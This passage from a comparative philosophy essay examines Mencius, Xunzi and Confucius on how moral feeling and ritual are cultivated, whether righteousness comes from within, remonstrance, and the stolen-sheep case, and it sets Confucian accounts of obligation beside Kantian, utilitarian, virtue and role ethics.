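Mencius argues that people are born with the feeling that ritual cultivates. In 2A6, he gives the example of a child about to fall into a well. He argues that anyone who suddenly saw this would feel alarm and distress, and not for selfish reasons such as wanting the parents' gratitude, hoping for praise from friends and neighbours, or disliking the sound of screaming. In *Mencius*, an annotated translation, Eno (2016) stresses that the encounter is sudden and that Mencius is describing how everyone would react, not what they would do about it. A person could therefore feel alarm without trying to help the child.

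Mencius was arguing against Yang Zhu, whose writings don't survive but who seems to have held that nothing is more natural than looking after oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius*, the child at the well is Mencius's most famous argument that human nature contains more than self-interest. A single unselfish reaction, however brief, is enough to make that point.

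Mencius calls four reactions the sprouts of virtues: compassion can grow into benevolence (ren), shame into righteousness (yi), deference into ritual propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom. He claims that everyone has these four as surely as they have four limbs, and that anyone who lacked one wouldn't be human. But his example of a child about to fall into a well is evidence only for compassion. There also seem to be people who would feel nothing at the sight of the child, and calling them "not human" looks like a way to avoid counting them as counterexamples. Mencius could reply that they no more refute him than a person born without an arm refutes the claim that humans have two. That is a fair defence of a claim about the species, but it doesn't help a person who lacks a sprout.

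The sprouts have to grow because someone who feels alarm for one child may do nothing about a famine. Mencius explains how this happens in a conversation with King Xuan of Qi (1A7). The king had seen a man leading an ox to slaughter so that its blood could consecrate a new bell. The ox looked to him like an innocent man going to execution, so he told his courtiers to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was saving money. Mencius believes he acted from compassion, but asks how the ox differed from the sheep if innocence mattered. The king laughs and admits that he doesn't know what he was thinking. Mencius tells him that he spared the ox because he had seen it and hadn't seen the sheep.

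The king's subjects are in the sheep's position because he doesn't have to watch them suffer. They are poor, and he is planning a war. Mencius tells him that a king whose kindness reaches an ox but not his people is like a man who can lift half a ton but not a feather. The king's failure to help them is like refusing to rub an old man's stiff joints, which anybody can do, rather than being unable to carry Mount Tai across the sea. Mencius says he should treat the old people in his own family as they deserve, and then extend that treatment to those in other families.

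The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks extension into steps. A person already responds well in one case but not in a similar one, as the king responds well to the ox but not to his subjects. To extend his response, the king has to notice the similarity, feel for his subjects what he felt for the ox, and change how he treats them. Since David Nivison reopened the question in 1980, scholars have argued about what leads a person from noticing the similarity to having the feeling.

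Mencius may be accusing the king of inconsistency. The verb for "extend" is tui, "to push", which Mohist logicians later used for showing an opponent that a claim he rejects is the same as one he accepts. Mencius argues in a similar way when an official proposes to lower an unjust tax a little now and wait until next year to end it. He compares the official to a thief who offers to cut down to one stolen chicken a month (3B8). But a king who only wanted to be consistent could have the ox killed too. Mencius doesn't even seem to want consistency about animals, since he tells the king there was no harm in sparing the ox and sacrificing the sheep.

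Mencius may instead be training the king's feelings. Bryan Van Norden, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, holds that recognising a similarity in the abstract isn't enough, and that for Mencius emotions are part of how people see a situation. (Wang Yangming later went further and denied that someone who fails to act really knows.) By bringing up the ox's frightened look, Mencius gets the king to see his subjects as frightened too. This reading fits the image of sprouts, and also the story in 2A2 of a farmer who killed his seedlings by tugging at them to help them grow. But training takes time, and Mencius insists that the king could protect his people now and chooses not to.

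Kwong-loi Shun describes Mencius as holding that people have emotional predispositions that already point toward goodness, which suggests a way to combine the two readings. The ox shows the king what he already cares about, so the demand to help his subjects comes from his own heart as well as from logic. The king can't make himself grieve for every farmer in Qi overnight, but he can change his policies and stop taking farmers from their fields in the growing season. Mencius recommends this, along with mulberry trees for silk and better village schools. In 4A1 he complains of rulers who have kind hearts and a reputation for kindness but whose people don't benefit from it, and compares them to a craftsman trying to draw a circle without a compass.

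Mencius thinks that even as people extend their care to others, they should care more for relatives than for strangers, and more for strangers than for animals (7A45). He asks a follower of Mozi whether the man really loves a neighbour's baby as much as his brother's child (3A5).

Yi grows by extension as well. Mencius argues in 7B31 that everyone has things they wouldn't do, and that they become righteous by extending that refusal to things they do now. Hardly anyone would break through a neighbour's wall to steal, but Mencius puts a gentleman in the same class as such a thief if he tries to get something out of someone by speaking when he shouldn't or keeping quiet when he should speak. The shop owner presumably wouldn't rob the courier, and Mencius would ask how different the email is from robbery.

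### Whether yi comes from inside

Gaozi, a rival of Mencius, agrees that ren (benevolence) is internal but holds that yi (righteousness) is external (6A4). He argues that he treats an older man as older because of the man's age, just as he calls a white thing white because it is white. In both cases, he is responding to something outside himself. Mencius replies that a white horse and a white man may be white in the same way, but nobody treats an old horse as they treat an old man. He also asks whether the righteous one is the old man or the person who respects him.

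Gaozi replies that he loves his own younger brother but not the brother of a man from Qin, so love depends on him and is internal. He respects old people from Chu as well as those in his own family, so respect depends on their age and is external. Mencius answers that people enjoy a roast cooked in Qin as much as one of their own, and asks whether the enjoyment of roast meat is external too.

Chong (2007) reports in *Debating human nature* that Arthur Waley, who translated the *Analects*, called the whole discussion "a mass of irrelevant analogies". D. C. Lau, who translated the *Mencius*, thought better of it. The roast analogy fairly illustrates that people can respond in the same way to things from everywhere and still be responding from something in themselves. It is less clear what Gaozi was denying. Law (2024), in *Mengziʼs Reception of Two All-Out Externality Statements on Yì 義*, compares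 six interpretations and finds this exchange fits all of them. For example, Gaozi might have meant that people have no natural disposition toward yi, that they can't discover what it requires by consulting their hearts, or that their feelings are irrelevant to whether they have done what it requires.

A second debate is about feelings (6A5). Meng Jizi asks Gongduzi, a follower of Mencius, whether he has more respect for his eldest brother or for a villager a year older than the brother, and for whom he would pour wine first. Gongduzi says he respects his brother more but would serve the villager first. Meng Jizi concludes that yi comes from outside, since Gongduzi feels respect for one man and serves the other. Mencius tells Gongduzi to bring up the sacrifices at which a younger brother plays the part of a dead ancestor. The family then honours the boy ahead of his uncle because of the position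 he occupies. Mencius says that respect ordinarily goes to the elder brother but for a moment goes to the villager.

Traditional commentators took Mencius to mean that the feelings move with the ceremony, so Gongduzi would feel more respect for the villager while pouring his wine. Law finds this hard to believe, especially of a little brother, and suggests a better argument. Serving someone first can express respect only because people normally do it for those they respect. A person can therefore do the right thing without the matching feeling, but only because in other cases the two go together. Similarly, the shop's standard apology for late parcels means something to customers only because people who apologise are usually sorry.

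On this reading, Mencius concedes that a person can sometimes satisfy yi without the feeling that usually goes with it. But he can still reject the claim that feelings are irrelevant, which Law attributes to Meng Jizi. The concession would also explain why Mencius, who attacks people for calling yi external, never calls it internal.

### Breaking a rule and dying for one

In *Mencius* 4A17, a debater named Chunyu Kun tries to trap Mencius by asking whether ritual forbids men and women to touch hands when they pass things to each other. Mencius says it does. Chunyu Kun then asks whether a man should pull his drowning sister-in-law out by the hand, and Mencius replies that only a wolf would let her drown. The ban on touching is ritual, and pulling her out is *quan* (權), usually translated as "discretion". The word also means the weight that a merchant slides along the beam of a scale until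 it balances the goods.

If discretion is like weighing, the rule against touching still has weight even when a woman's life outweighs it. Mencius uses the same image in 6B1, when someone asks whether a man should starve to death rather than break the ritual rules about food. He answers that gold is heavier than feathers, but this does not mean that a gold buckle is heavier than a cartload of feathers. Some points of ritual matter less than starvation, but a man who could eat only by twisting his elder brother's arm and snatching his food should go without.

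Chunyu Kun then says that the whole world is drowning and asks why Mencius doesn't give it a hand. He seems to be hinting that Mencius should be less fussy about the terms on which he serves rulers. Mencius answers that one rescues the world with the Way, and asks whether Chunyu Kun expects him to do it by hand. A man can break the rule about touching and still save his sister-in-law, but an adviser who gives up his principles to get a hearing can no longer offer the advice the ruler needed.

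When people have discretion, a clever person can nearly always find a reason for what he wants to do. Mencius accepted gold from Song and Xue but refused it in Qi, and when a student accused him of inconsistency, he gave a reason for each decision (2B3). The gift in Song was for his journey and the one in Xue was for his protection, but the one in Qi had no purpose, so he saw it as an attempt to buy him. These distinctions are reasonable. His conduct in 2B2 is harder to defend, because he claimed to be ill to avoid a summons to court and then went out visiting the next day. Eno calls Mencius brilliant but thinks some of his self-justifications are facile enough to undermine his philosophy. Mencius offers no procedure for catching such excuses and relies instead on the character of the person making the judgment.

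In *Mencius* 6A10, Mencius weighs yi (righteousness) against life. He likes both fish and bear's paw, but if he can't have both, he'll take the bear's paw. In the same way, he wants both life and yi, but if he can't have both, he'll take yi. He argues that people must want some things more than life, because otherwise they would do anything to stay alive, and they don't. He holds that this is true of ordinary people as well as unusually good ones. A starving traveller will refuse rice and soup offered with a shout of contempt, and even a beggar won't take food that someone has trampled on.

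This example provides the evidence for shame that was missing from the story of the well. Many starving people would surely eat the rice, and nobody should blame them, but the example still works if they would feel the insult as they ate. Mencius is more interested in a man who would refuse the soup but accepts an enormous salary without asking whether he should, because he wants a fine house, wives and concubines, and the gratitude of poor acquaintances. This man gives up yi for luxuries when he wouldn't have given it up to save his life, and Mencius says that he has lost his original heart. So for Mencius, yi is itself something people desire, and when they see clearly they want it more than anything they might have to give up for it.

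### Xunzi's crooked wood

Xunzi thought people started out with much less than this. He says they are fond of profit from birth, and that following their inclinations leads them to fight and rob each other (ch. 23). He concludes that human nature is bad and that whatever is good in people comes from wei (偽), deliberate effort. He compares moral training to steaming a crooked piece of wood and pressing it against a frame until it is straight.

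Xunzi and Mencius disagreed partly about what "human nature" means. Mencius used the term for what people grow into under good conditions, whereas Xunzi used it only for what they have at birth without learning. Both thought that anyone could become good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*. To do so, Mencius told people to look inward, while Xunzi told them to find a teacher and practise the rituals.

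Xunzi explains at the start of chapter 19 why rituals exist. When people lack what they desire, they seek it, and if nothing limits their seeking, they fight. Fighting leads to disorder, and disorder leads to poverty. The ancient kings hated this disorder and created ritual and yi to give people different shares, so that desires wouldn't use up the goods and the goods wouldn't fall short of the desires. Xunzi describes ritual as nourishing desires, because it preserves the goods that satisfy them, and he doesn't ask people to want less for its own sake.

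Ritual also changes the people who take part. At the village wine ceremony, the host fetches the guest of honour in person but lets the others make their own way. The guests then toast each other in order of age. Taking part teaches them that a party can respect rank and still include everyone, and that people can relax without becoming rowdy. Mourning rituals help people manage grief so strong that it could disable them, and three years of mourning for a parent gives that grief a form and an end.

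If people become good through ritual, and sages created ritual, it isn't obvious how the first sages became good. Xunzi answers that the heart-mind can learn. It stores and connects what people perceive, distinguishes clear thought from fantasy, and directs the rest of the body. The sages used it to work out how human beings could live well, and they left rituals as guides, like markers that show where a river is dangerous to ford (ch. 17).

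Scholars disagree about whether the sages found the Way or made it. In chapter 8, Xunzi writes that the Way isn't the Way of Heaven or of Earth but the one that people follow, which some take to mean that people construct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people discover it, because Xunzi insists that human practices must respond to the seasons and that ritual must follow distinctions people naturally draw, such as the one between old and young. The two views may be closer than they look, because even a Way that people construct would have to fit facts they didn't choose, just as a bridge has to suit its river.

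### Telling a father or a ruler that he is wrong

All three thinkers expected a good person to object to wrongdoing, but how far the person could go depended on whose wrongdoing it was. *Analects* 4.18 describes how a child should object to a parent with the word *ji*, which suggests hinting, or speaking up while the fault is still slight. The child stays respectful and endures any resulting trouble without resentment. This seems meant to let the parent change their mind without a quarrel. Mencius worried about moral criticism within families even when it was justified, because fathers and sons who keep correcting each other grow apart (4A18). He thought it suited friends better (4B30).

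In the *Record of Ritual*, a son whose parents have ignored his advice three times follows them in tears, but a minister whose ruler has done the same leaves. The shop owner's accountant could likewise resign over the email to the customer, while the owner's nephew would still be family. In *Mencius* 2B5, Mencius asks a judge in Qi why he has been in office for months without advising the king. The judge then advises the king, is ignored, and resigns.

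Ministers who are related to the ruler have to do more, because they can't leave the family. Mencius tells King Xuan that they should replace a ruler who has serious faults and ignores repeated warnings (5B9). The king's face changes colour, and Mencius reminds him that he had asked the question. Mencius doesn't consider this kind of frankness disrespectful. He describes respect for a ruler as setting out what is good and shutting out what is bad, and he thinks that anyone who says "My ruler isn't capable of it" is robbing him (4A1).

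In chapter 13, Xunzi ranks what an adviser can do after a ruler refuses to listen. The adviser can leave, or die for his advice. He can join with the other officials to force the ruler to change course, or defy an order and use the ruler's own authority to save the state. Xunzi praises people who do any of these.

In chapter 29, Xunzi tells sons to follow yi rather than their fathers, and he counts being filial at home and respectful elsewhere as only minor good conduct. A son should refuse orders that would disgrace his parents, endanger them, or make them live like beasts. In the same chapter, Confucius says that a son is not filial just because he obeys his father. The son must first consider carefully what his father wants.

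The rule is less radical than it sounds, because in all three cases the son disobeys for his parents' sake. Xunzi doesn't discuss an order that would hurt only a stranger, such as a courier. He may have thought no further case was necessary because a father who cheats strangers disgraces himself, but that reasoning makes the stranger's protection depend on the family's reputation.

### Where the authority comes from

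If the shop owner asked a Confucian "Who says?", the answer could be Heaven, the owner's own heart-mind, the order of society, or the owner's role. Modern interpreters who read Confucianism through Kant, the virtues or roles emphasise different answers.

The *Doctrine of the Mean* opens by defining human nature as what Heaven commands, the Way as following that nature, and teaching as cultivating the Way. On this view, norms bind people because they are part of the nature Heaven gave people. A. C. Graham thought that Mencius's version was circular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mencius*. If human nature is how people develop in a healthy environment, and a healthy environment is one that makes people good, then human nature is good by definition. Mencius comes close to admitting that he chose what to count as human nature, since he grants in 7B24 that the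 desires of the mouth and eyes are natural too, but adds that a gentleman doesn't call them his nature.

Van Norden replies that the account depends on claims that could turn out to be false, for instance that people show less compassion when they are hungry. He seems right that this keeps the account from being empty. But that makes it a theory of how people become good, and someone who doubts whether to become good can still ask why Heaven's plan should matter to them. Xunzi could not have appealed to a plan, because for him Heaven is more like the regular course of nature and doesn't intervene in human affairs.

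On a more personal account, people are bound by what their own heart-minds approve of. Mencius compares the heart's pleasure in yi to the mouth's pleasure in meat (6A7). Xunzi observes that some people who want to live choose death because they can't approve of living on the terms available (chapter 22). Mencius thinks such people want yi more than life, while Xunzi thinks their heart-minds overrule what they want.

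Both views have trouble with Zai Wo, a student who tells Confucius that one year of mourning is enough, not three (*Analects* 17.21). Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade after a year. Zai Wo says he would. "Then do it," Confucius tells him, and after Zai Wo leaves, Confucius says that he lacks ren. Mencius could reply that Zai Wo's heart is unfit to judge. In 6A8 he describes Ox Mountain, which is so bare from felling and grazing that people suppose it never had trees, and he thinks that neglect can do the same to a heart. This may well be true of Zai Wo, but then the authority lies with the heart he would have had under better care, and Mencius would need to define better care as something other than care that makes people agree with Confucius.

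Xunzi defends ritual on the ground that without it there would be disorder and everyone would be worse off. This doesn't give people a reason not to break the rules in secret, since one hidden theft won't bring back the disorder that the ancient kings hated. Hume had no argument that would satisfy his sensible knave, and Xunzi doesn't have one either. Xunzi can say that ritual changes what people want, so that someone who has practised it for twenty years no longer sees it as something to put up with for the sake of peace, even if he knows exactly what it is for. Xunzi's gentleman performs the rain sacrifice although he knows it would have rained anyway (ch. 17), whereas people who believed Mandeville's story about the politicians would probably give up on virtue. The usefulness of ritual is therefore a good reason to maintain it and teach it to children, but a much weaker reason for an adult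 knave to start practising it.

A person's role is the most ordinary reason to act. When a duke asks about government, Confucius tells him that rulers should be rulers, ministers ministers, fathers fathers and sons sons (12.11). A son who needs a further reason to visit his sick father doesn't fully understand what it means to have a father. But roles can also require actions that look wrong. Confucius approves of a son who covers up his father's theft of a sheep, and Cohen's Mafioso was also loyal to a role.

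Confucians can reply that a role has standards, which the person who occupies it may fail to meet. King Xuan asked Mencius whether a subject may kill his king, referring to the last Shang ruler, a notorious tyrant (1B8). Mencius said he had heard of the execution of a mere fellow, but not of the killing of a king. By abusing his people, the tyrant had lost a king's claim on his subjects. This is a strong reply, but it makes a role's authority depend on an idea of what kings and fathers are for, and that idea needs a source, perhaps compassion or the needs of a peaceful society. Neither would determine whose sick father a particular person should visit.

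## Whether the two traditions agree on what makes norms binding

A Kantian, a utilitarian, an Aristotelian and a Confucian would all tell the shop owner not to blame the courier. This is only weak evidence that the two traditions agree, because hardly anyone would defend blaming a courier for one's own mistake. Cases in which a person owes one thing to a parent and another to a stranger, such as a famous one in the *Analects*, are a better test.

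### The stolen sheep

In *Analects* 13.18, the governor of She boasts to Confucius about a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that upright people in his village behave differently. Fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and he says uprightness is found in doing so.

In the early 2000s the philosopher Liu Qingping started a long argument in China by calling this passage, along with two from the *Mencius*, a source of corruption in Chinese society. In *Mencius* 7A35, a student asks what the sage-king Shun would have done if his father had killed someone. Mencius says that Shun couldn't have stopped the judge from making the arrest, but would have given up the throne, carried his father off in secret and lived happily with him by the sea. In 5A3, Shun gives a territory to his brother Xiang, who had spent his days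 plotting to kill Shun.

In *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?*, Liu (2009) accepts that people may care more for their own families. In his example, someone who can save only one of two drowning people, his mother or a stranger, may save his mother but may not use the stranger as a springboard to reach her. Liu's principle is "harm no one and benefit humans", and he thinks Confucians accept it too, since Mencius says that the sages wouldn't have killed one innocent person to gain an empire (2A2). He argues that they drop it as soon as a relative is involved. When the philosopher Bryan Van Norden suggested that the sheep's owner was a wealthy landowner, Liu replied that the sheep might equally have been all that a poor family had. He also asked whether Confucians would still defend Shun if Shun's father had murdered one of *their* parents out of malice.

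Liu's principle fits some of his cases better than others. Xiang's subjects had to support a ruler who had done nothing to deserve his position, so Shun's favour to his brother plainly burdened them. But a son who says nothing about the sheep fails to help its owner without taking anything from him. The swimmer also fails to help the stranger, so Liu needs a reason to count only the son's failure as harm. Liu could point out that the swimmer can't save both people, whereas the son could help the owner by speaking, and that the son's silence protects something his father has no right to.

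Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, reviews the usual defences of Confucius's view that a son should not disclose his father's theft, and explains why critics reject them. One defence is that a stable society depends on harmonious families. Critics reply that if every family hid its criminals, nobody would be punished. Another is that love of others grows from love of family, so one may sacrifice a branch to save the root. Critics reply that a gardener who finds a diseased root treats it. Some defenders also say that morality can't require what most people are unable to do. Critics reply that a son who did testify would then deserve extra praise, but Confucius gives him none.

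Huang's own defence of the son's silence depends on the son then trying to correct his father. He argues that an upright person, for Confucius, also straightens out crooked people, in this case the father. A father whose son has denounced him will be too angry to listen. If the son keeps quiet in public, he can keep urging his father in private to return the sheep. Punishment might deter the father from stealing again, but Confucius says elsewhere that it doesn't teach people shame (2.3). Huang leaves the investigation to the authorities and thinks the son shouldn't obstruct them.

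This makes Confucius's answer attractive when the loss is one sheep and the father is open to persuasion. It works less well for the owner, whose chances of getting the sheep back depend on whether the son can persuade his father to return it. The passage itself also doesn't mention remonstrance. Huang cites Shun as evidence that a filial son doesn't obstruct justice, because Shun lets the judge arrest his father. But Shun then secretly carries his father away, which is hard to distinguish from obstruction.

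Ancient Chinese writers also found such cases hard. Huang retells a story from the *Records of the Historian* about Shi She, a chief minister of Chu, who chased a murderer and discovered it was his father. Shi She let his father go and reported himself to the king. The king offered to pardon him, but Shi She killed himself because he thought arresting his father would have been unfilial and letting him go was disloyal.

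A Kantian would probably distinguish silence from lying. If everyone lied to protect relatives, magistrates would stop believing relatives, and the lie would fail for the same reason as the borrower's false promise. Silence would still work if everyone practised it, because a magistrate who expects it still learns nothing. So a Kantian might let the son say nothing, but could hardly call it upright to help his father keep the sheep, since the owner never agreed to provide for their family. Deng Xiaomang, a prominent Kant scholar, took Liu's side in the Chinese debate.

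A utilitarian would compare the results. If the father can be persuaded to return the sheep, settling the matter quietly is probably better than a trial that breaks up the family. If he is a murderer who may kill again, the son should report him. Their kinship matters only through its effects, and the early utilitarian William Godwin asked in 1793 what magic there was in the word "my" that could outweigh impartial truth. A utilitarian could still support a law that excuses relatives from testifying, as some European countries do, because forced testimony damages families and encourages perjury. Yang reads the passage in light of such privileges in *Reframing the issue in 13.18 of the analects of Confucius*. But these privileges only *permit* a son to keep quiet, while Confucius says that an upright son does.

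Plato's *Euthyphro* is about a man on his way to prosecute his father. A labourer had killed one of the family's slaves, and the father tied the labourer up, threw him into a ditch and left him to die there while sending for advice. Euthyphro thinks it is ridiculous to care whether the dead man was a relative or a stranger, but his family thinks it is impious for a son to prosecute his father. Without saying who is right, Socrates asks what piety is, and whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro hurries away without ever giving a satisfactory answer.

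The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the two stories: Confucius gives a practical answer without a theory, while Socrates searches for a theory and never reaches an answer. But Socrates's question also applies to Confucius: is it right to cover up for one's father because upright people do it, or do upright people do it because it is right? Confucius doesn't discuss this, and someone deciding what to do about a worse crime than stealing a sheep would need to know.

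Euthyphro's Athenian relatives agree with the people in Confucius's village that a son should not turn in his father, while Liu and Deng are closer to Euthyphro. So is Mozi, who thought that exclusive concern for one's own family led powerful families to ruin weaker ones. Because people within each tradition disagree about the case of the stolen sheep, it can't show that Confucians as a group reach one verdict and Western philosophers another.

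### Doing as one would be done by

The two traditions could disagree about particular cases and still use the same kinds of moral concept. The best candidate for a shared concept is shu, which resembles the Golden Rule of doing to others whatever we would want them to do to us (Matthew 7:12). Writers often group Kant's test of universal law with these two as a more careful version of the same idea.

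The most visible difference between shu and the Gospel's rule probably matters little. Shu is stated negatively, as a rule about what not to do to others, so it seems to require less. But Confucius also says that people with ren who want to establish themselves help to establish others (Analects 6.30), and Jewish writers used the negative form long before Matthew.

A bigger difference concerns rank. Lee (2022) argues in *The Golden Rule, Humanity, and Equality* that the Golden Rule presupposes that the two people are equals, whereas Confucius connects shu with ren mainly to support a ruler's duty to care for the people he rules. Under a literal reading of the Golden Rule, a ten-year-old should treat his father as he would like his father to treat him, which might mean letting his father stay up late. Confucius avoids this problem in chapter 13 of the *Doctrine of the Mean* by keeping the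 roles fixed, saying that he hasn't yet managed to serve his father as he would expect his own son to serve him. But Lee doesn't think that shu simply reinforces hierarchy, because a ruler who asks what he would want if he were a subject has to think of the subject, briefly, as a fellow human being.

Kant argued in a footnote to the *Groundwork* that the Golden Rule can't be a universal law because it doesn't explain duties to oneself or the duty to help others. Many people, he thought, would gladly go without help if they never had to give any. He also objected that a criminal could use the rule to argue against the judge who punishes him. Kant's own test doesn't depend on what anyone would like to receive.

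The Golden Rule, shu and Kant's test can give different answers if the shop owner wouldn't mind suppliers telling small lies about couriers. The Golden Rule, as it stands, permits the owner to send the email. So does shu in its shortest form, although the version based on positions could be stricter, because it depends on what a customer may expect from a shop, not on what this owner would tolerate. Kant's test forbids the lie however tolerant the owner is, because the excuse would stop working if every shop used it.

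Neither shu nor the Golden Rule specifies whose place to take. The sheep thief's son can imagine being his father, who would want him to keep quiet, or the owner, who would want him to speak. Liu's question about a murdered parent is an attempt to make Shun's defenders take the victim's place. Kant's test doesn't require the son to choose between the father and the owner, but its result depends on how he describes his maxim.

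Shu and the Golden Rule also function differently. Jeffrey Wattles, in *Confucian golden rule*, notes that early Chinese thinkers connected the rule with conscientiousness and the character of the person applying it, and never isolated it as an independent test of right action. They therefore didn't need to address the clever counterexamples that trouble Western philosophers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* suggests that the Western rule may not need much imagination either, since people can follow it by keeping to accepted customs of reciprocity. If so, the Golden Rule as most people practise it is closer to Confucian ritual than to Kant's ethics.

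How far the two traditions agree depends on the level of detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about rights. Chinese and Western thinkers both recognise rights if a right is just a justified claim that others must respect, but a common notion is much harder to find if a right must also hold independently of any view of the good life. Similarly, thinkers in both traditions tell people to correct their bias toward themselves by imagining how things look to someone else, but they have no shared account of who that person is or which of that person's wishes count.

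### Kant, Aristotle or neither

Modern interpreters who compare the source of obligation in the two traditions have read Confucianism in three main ways. Each reading is either similar to a different Western theory or distinct from all of them.

The philosopher Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), who translated Kant's three *Critiques* into Chinese, thought Mencius had discovered moral autonomy some two thousand years before Kant. Mencius denied that yi (rightness) is external, and Mou took him to mean that the heart-mind gives itself the moral law. Mou also thought Mencius's account improved on Kant's. In Kant's theory, people must assume they are free because they can't observe their own freedom. Mou held that they do encounter their free moral mind directly, for instance in the alarm they feel when they see a child about to fall into a well.

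On Mou's account, the two traditions would agree on the source of moral norms, but he reaches this agreement by changing Kant. For Kant, compassion can't be what makes helping a duty, because someone who feels none has the same duty. Mou makes the feeling part of the moral law. He also denied that all Confucians accepted autonomy. He thought Zhu Xi did not, because Zhu told people to look for moral principle in things outside the mind. If Mou is right, Zhu, the most influential Neo-Confucian, disagreed with Mencius about why norms bind.

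The German sinologist Heiner Roetz reaches a similar conclusion without Mou's metaphysics. In *Confucian Ethics of the Axial Age* (1993) he uses Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, in which children first obey to avoid punishment, most people later follow their group's expectations, and a few end up judging those expectations by their own principles. Roetz argues that the early Confucians reached this last stage. Confucius says that an army can lose its commander but nobody can take away even a common man's will (9.26), and that one shouldn't give way even to one's teacher where ren is at stake (15.36).

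These passages are good evidence of independent judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three meanings of autonomy: putting the individual's interests before the group's, having a wide choice of ways to live, and living by one's own understanding of what is right. It finds that Confucians broadly accept the third, though none of the classical thinkers argued that ministers who criticise a ruler need protection from his anger. Kant, however, used autonomy to mean that the rational will is the *author* of the moral law. A minister who died defying his ruler could still believe that the law he died for came from Heaven. The agreement Roetz finds is therefore about whose judgment a person should follow, and it leaves open where that judgment gets its authority.

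A second group reads Confucianism as virtue ethics, which Sim (2023) describes as focusing on how a person's character enables them to act well in particular situations, rather than on universal principles. In *Virtue Ethics and Consequentialism in Early Chinese Philosophy* (2007), Van Norden looks for four things in such an ethics: accounts of a flourishing life, the virtues that contribute to it, how people acquire those virtues, and what human beings are like. He finds all four in Mencius. Stephen Angle makes a similar case for the Neo-Confucians in *Sagehood* (2009).

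On this reading, Mencius and Aristotle both explain why people should be good by appealing to the sort of creature people are. Their explanations also share a difficulty. Mencius compared the sprouts of virtue to limbs and Anscombe compared the virtues to teeth, but describing a healthy specimen doesn't explain why someone who lacks a virtue must acquire it.

The virtues differ a good deal in content. Aristotle has no virtue corresponding to ren and gives ritual no comparable part in forming character. Philip Ivanhoe, who favours a virtue reading of Mencius, distinguishes virtue ethics based on flourishing, as in Aristotle, from the kind based on sentiment, as in Hume. Mencius's example of the child at the well fits Hume's kind at least as well as Aristotle's. The encyclopedia also warns against a stricter use of the term "virtue ethics", on which an act is right *because* a virtuous person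 would do it. The classical Confucians say too little about whether this is so to count as taking a side. Socrates would have asked the same question about the upright son, and the virtue reading can't answer it for Confucius.

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont reject comparisons of Confucian ethics to either Kant's or Aristotle's. They describe a person as the sum of the roles he or she lives with other people, such as daughter, neighbour and teacher. On their view, nobody exists first and then takes on duties, and Ames holds that people become benevolent together or not at all. This would separate Confucianism from Kant, who looks for a law that binds any rational being, and from readings of Aristotle on which he describes the excellences of individuals.

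Angle's main objection is practical. Ames wants Confucianism to change how Western philosophers think about persons, but Angle doubts that an unfamiliar category will do this if its defenders begin by stressing how foreign it is. Virtue ethics gives readers a familiar starting point, and it needn't imply that people acquire their virtues alone. In *Role ethics as virtue ethics?*, an online discussion among specialists, a defender of Ames replied that treating role ethics as a variety of something Western would diminish what is unique about it. The dispute is partly about labels, and Angle could win it without showing that Ames has misread the *Analects*.

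Other objections are more serious. *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2021) reports the philosopher Daniel Bell's argument that people need moral standards from outside their roles, because the duties attached to a role change over time and roles conflict. Kathleen Higgins worries that strong demands to conform to family roles will oppress people who perform them in unusual ways. Ni Peimin defends Ames and Rosemont by replying that they never meant roles to supply fixed rules. In their account, people work out what is right through particular relationships, so a son has to consider his own father rather than fathers in general.

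Ni's reply helps with Higgins's worry, but it gives very little guidance to the sheep thief's son, who is also the owner's neighbour and the ruler's subject. Ames does offer a standard, which is that moral conduct helps people grow in the roles and relations they share. But to apply this, the son would need to know what counts as growth, and any answer is likely to resemble an account of flourishing, which would bring Ames back toward Aristotle.

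Role ethics is less foreign to the West than Ames suggests. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus derived duties from roles such as sibling, guest and citizen. Zhu and colleagues point out, however, that he put a universal human role above these, whereas for Confucians all roles start from the family.

The two traditions don't agree on what makes norms binding under any of these readings, but some individual thinkers come close to each other. Mencius and Aristotle both appeal to human nature. Xunzi explains ritual as a solution to conflict over scarce goods, which is nearer to Hume's account of conventions than to anything in Mencius. No early Confucian argues, as Kant does, from the idea of a rational will alone.

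### Looking for common ground

Some philosophers look for agreement that doesn't depend on a shared source. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), Shannon Vallor compares Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics and finds seven practices of moral self-cultivation in all three. In each tradition, people form good habits, understand themselves through their relationships, examine themselves, and deliberately direct their moral development. They also learn to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge what it calls for, and extend their concern appropriately to others. Vallor thinks people living with new technologies need these practices because nobody can predict which rules they will need.

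The comparison is convincing as an account of how people become good. All three traditions distrust anyone who has learned the right answers but hasn't practised. It is less helpful about the sheep, because there they disagree about what counts as appropriate concern. Confucians and Buddhists both practise extending concern, but a Confucian cares more for a father than for a stranger, while many Buddhists aim at equal compassion for every creature that can suffer.

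In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Pak-Hang Wong argues that earlier attempts to bring Confucian values into the ethics of technology, including Vallor's and his own, paid too little attention to li. He draws on Joel Kupperman's criticism that Western ethics concentrates on rare, dramatic decisions and ignores the style in which people treat each other every day. A child who mumbles "thank you" only because a parent insisted says the right words without conveying any thanks. In *Analects* 2.7, Confucius says that people feed their dogs and horses too, so feeding one's parents without respect isn't filial.

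Amy Olberding develops this idea in *The Wrong of Rudeness* (2019). She argues that the early Confucians didn't distinguish good manners from political civility, because both communicate respect, consideration and toleration. Her view also offers a reply to Foot's argument about etiquette. A guest may think the rule about answering invitations is silly, but his host will take the wrong sort of reply as a slight. The reason to follow the rule is what breaking it conveys to another person.

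This seems true of many manners, and Darwall could accept it, since a host who feels slighted has a complaint. But the argument relies on a duty to show respect, and etiquette can't be the source of that duty. Olberding therefore finds common ground in how people express respect, and a Kantian and a Confucian could both accept her argument without agreeing on why other people deserve respect.

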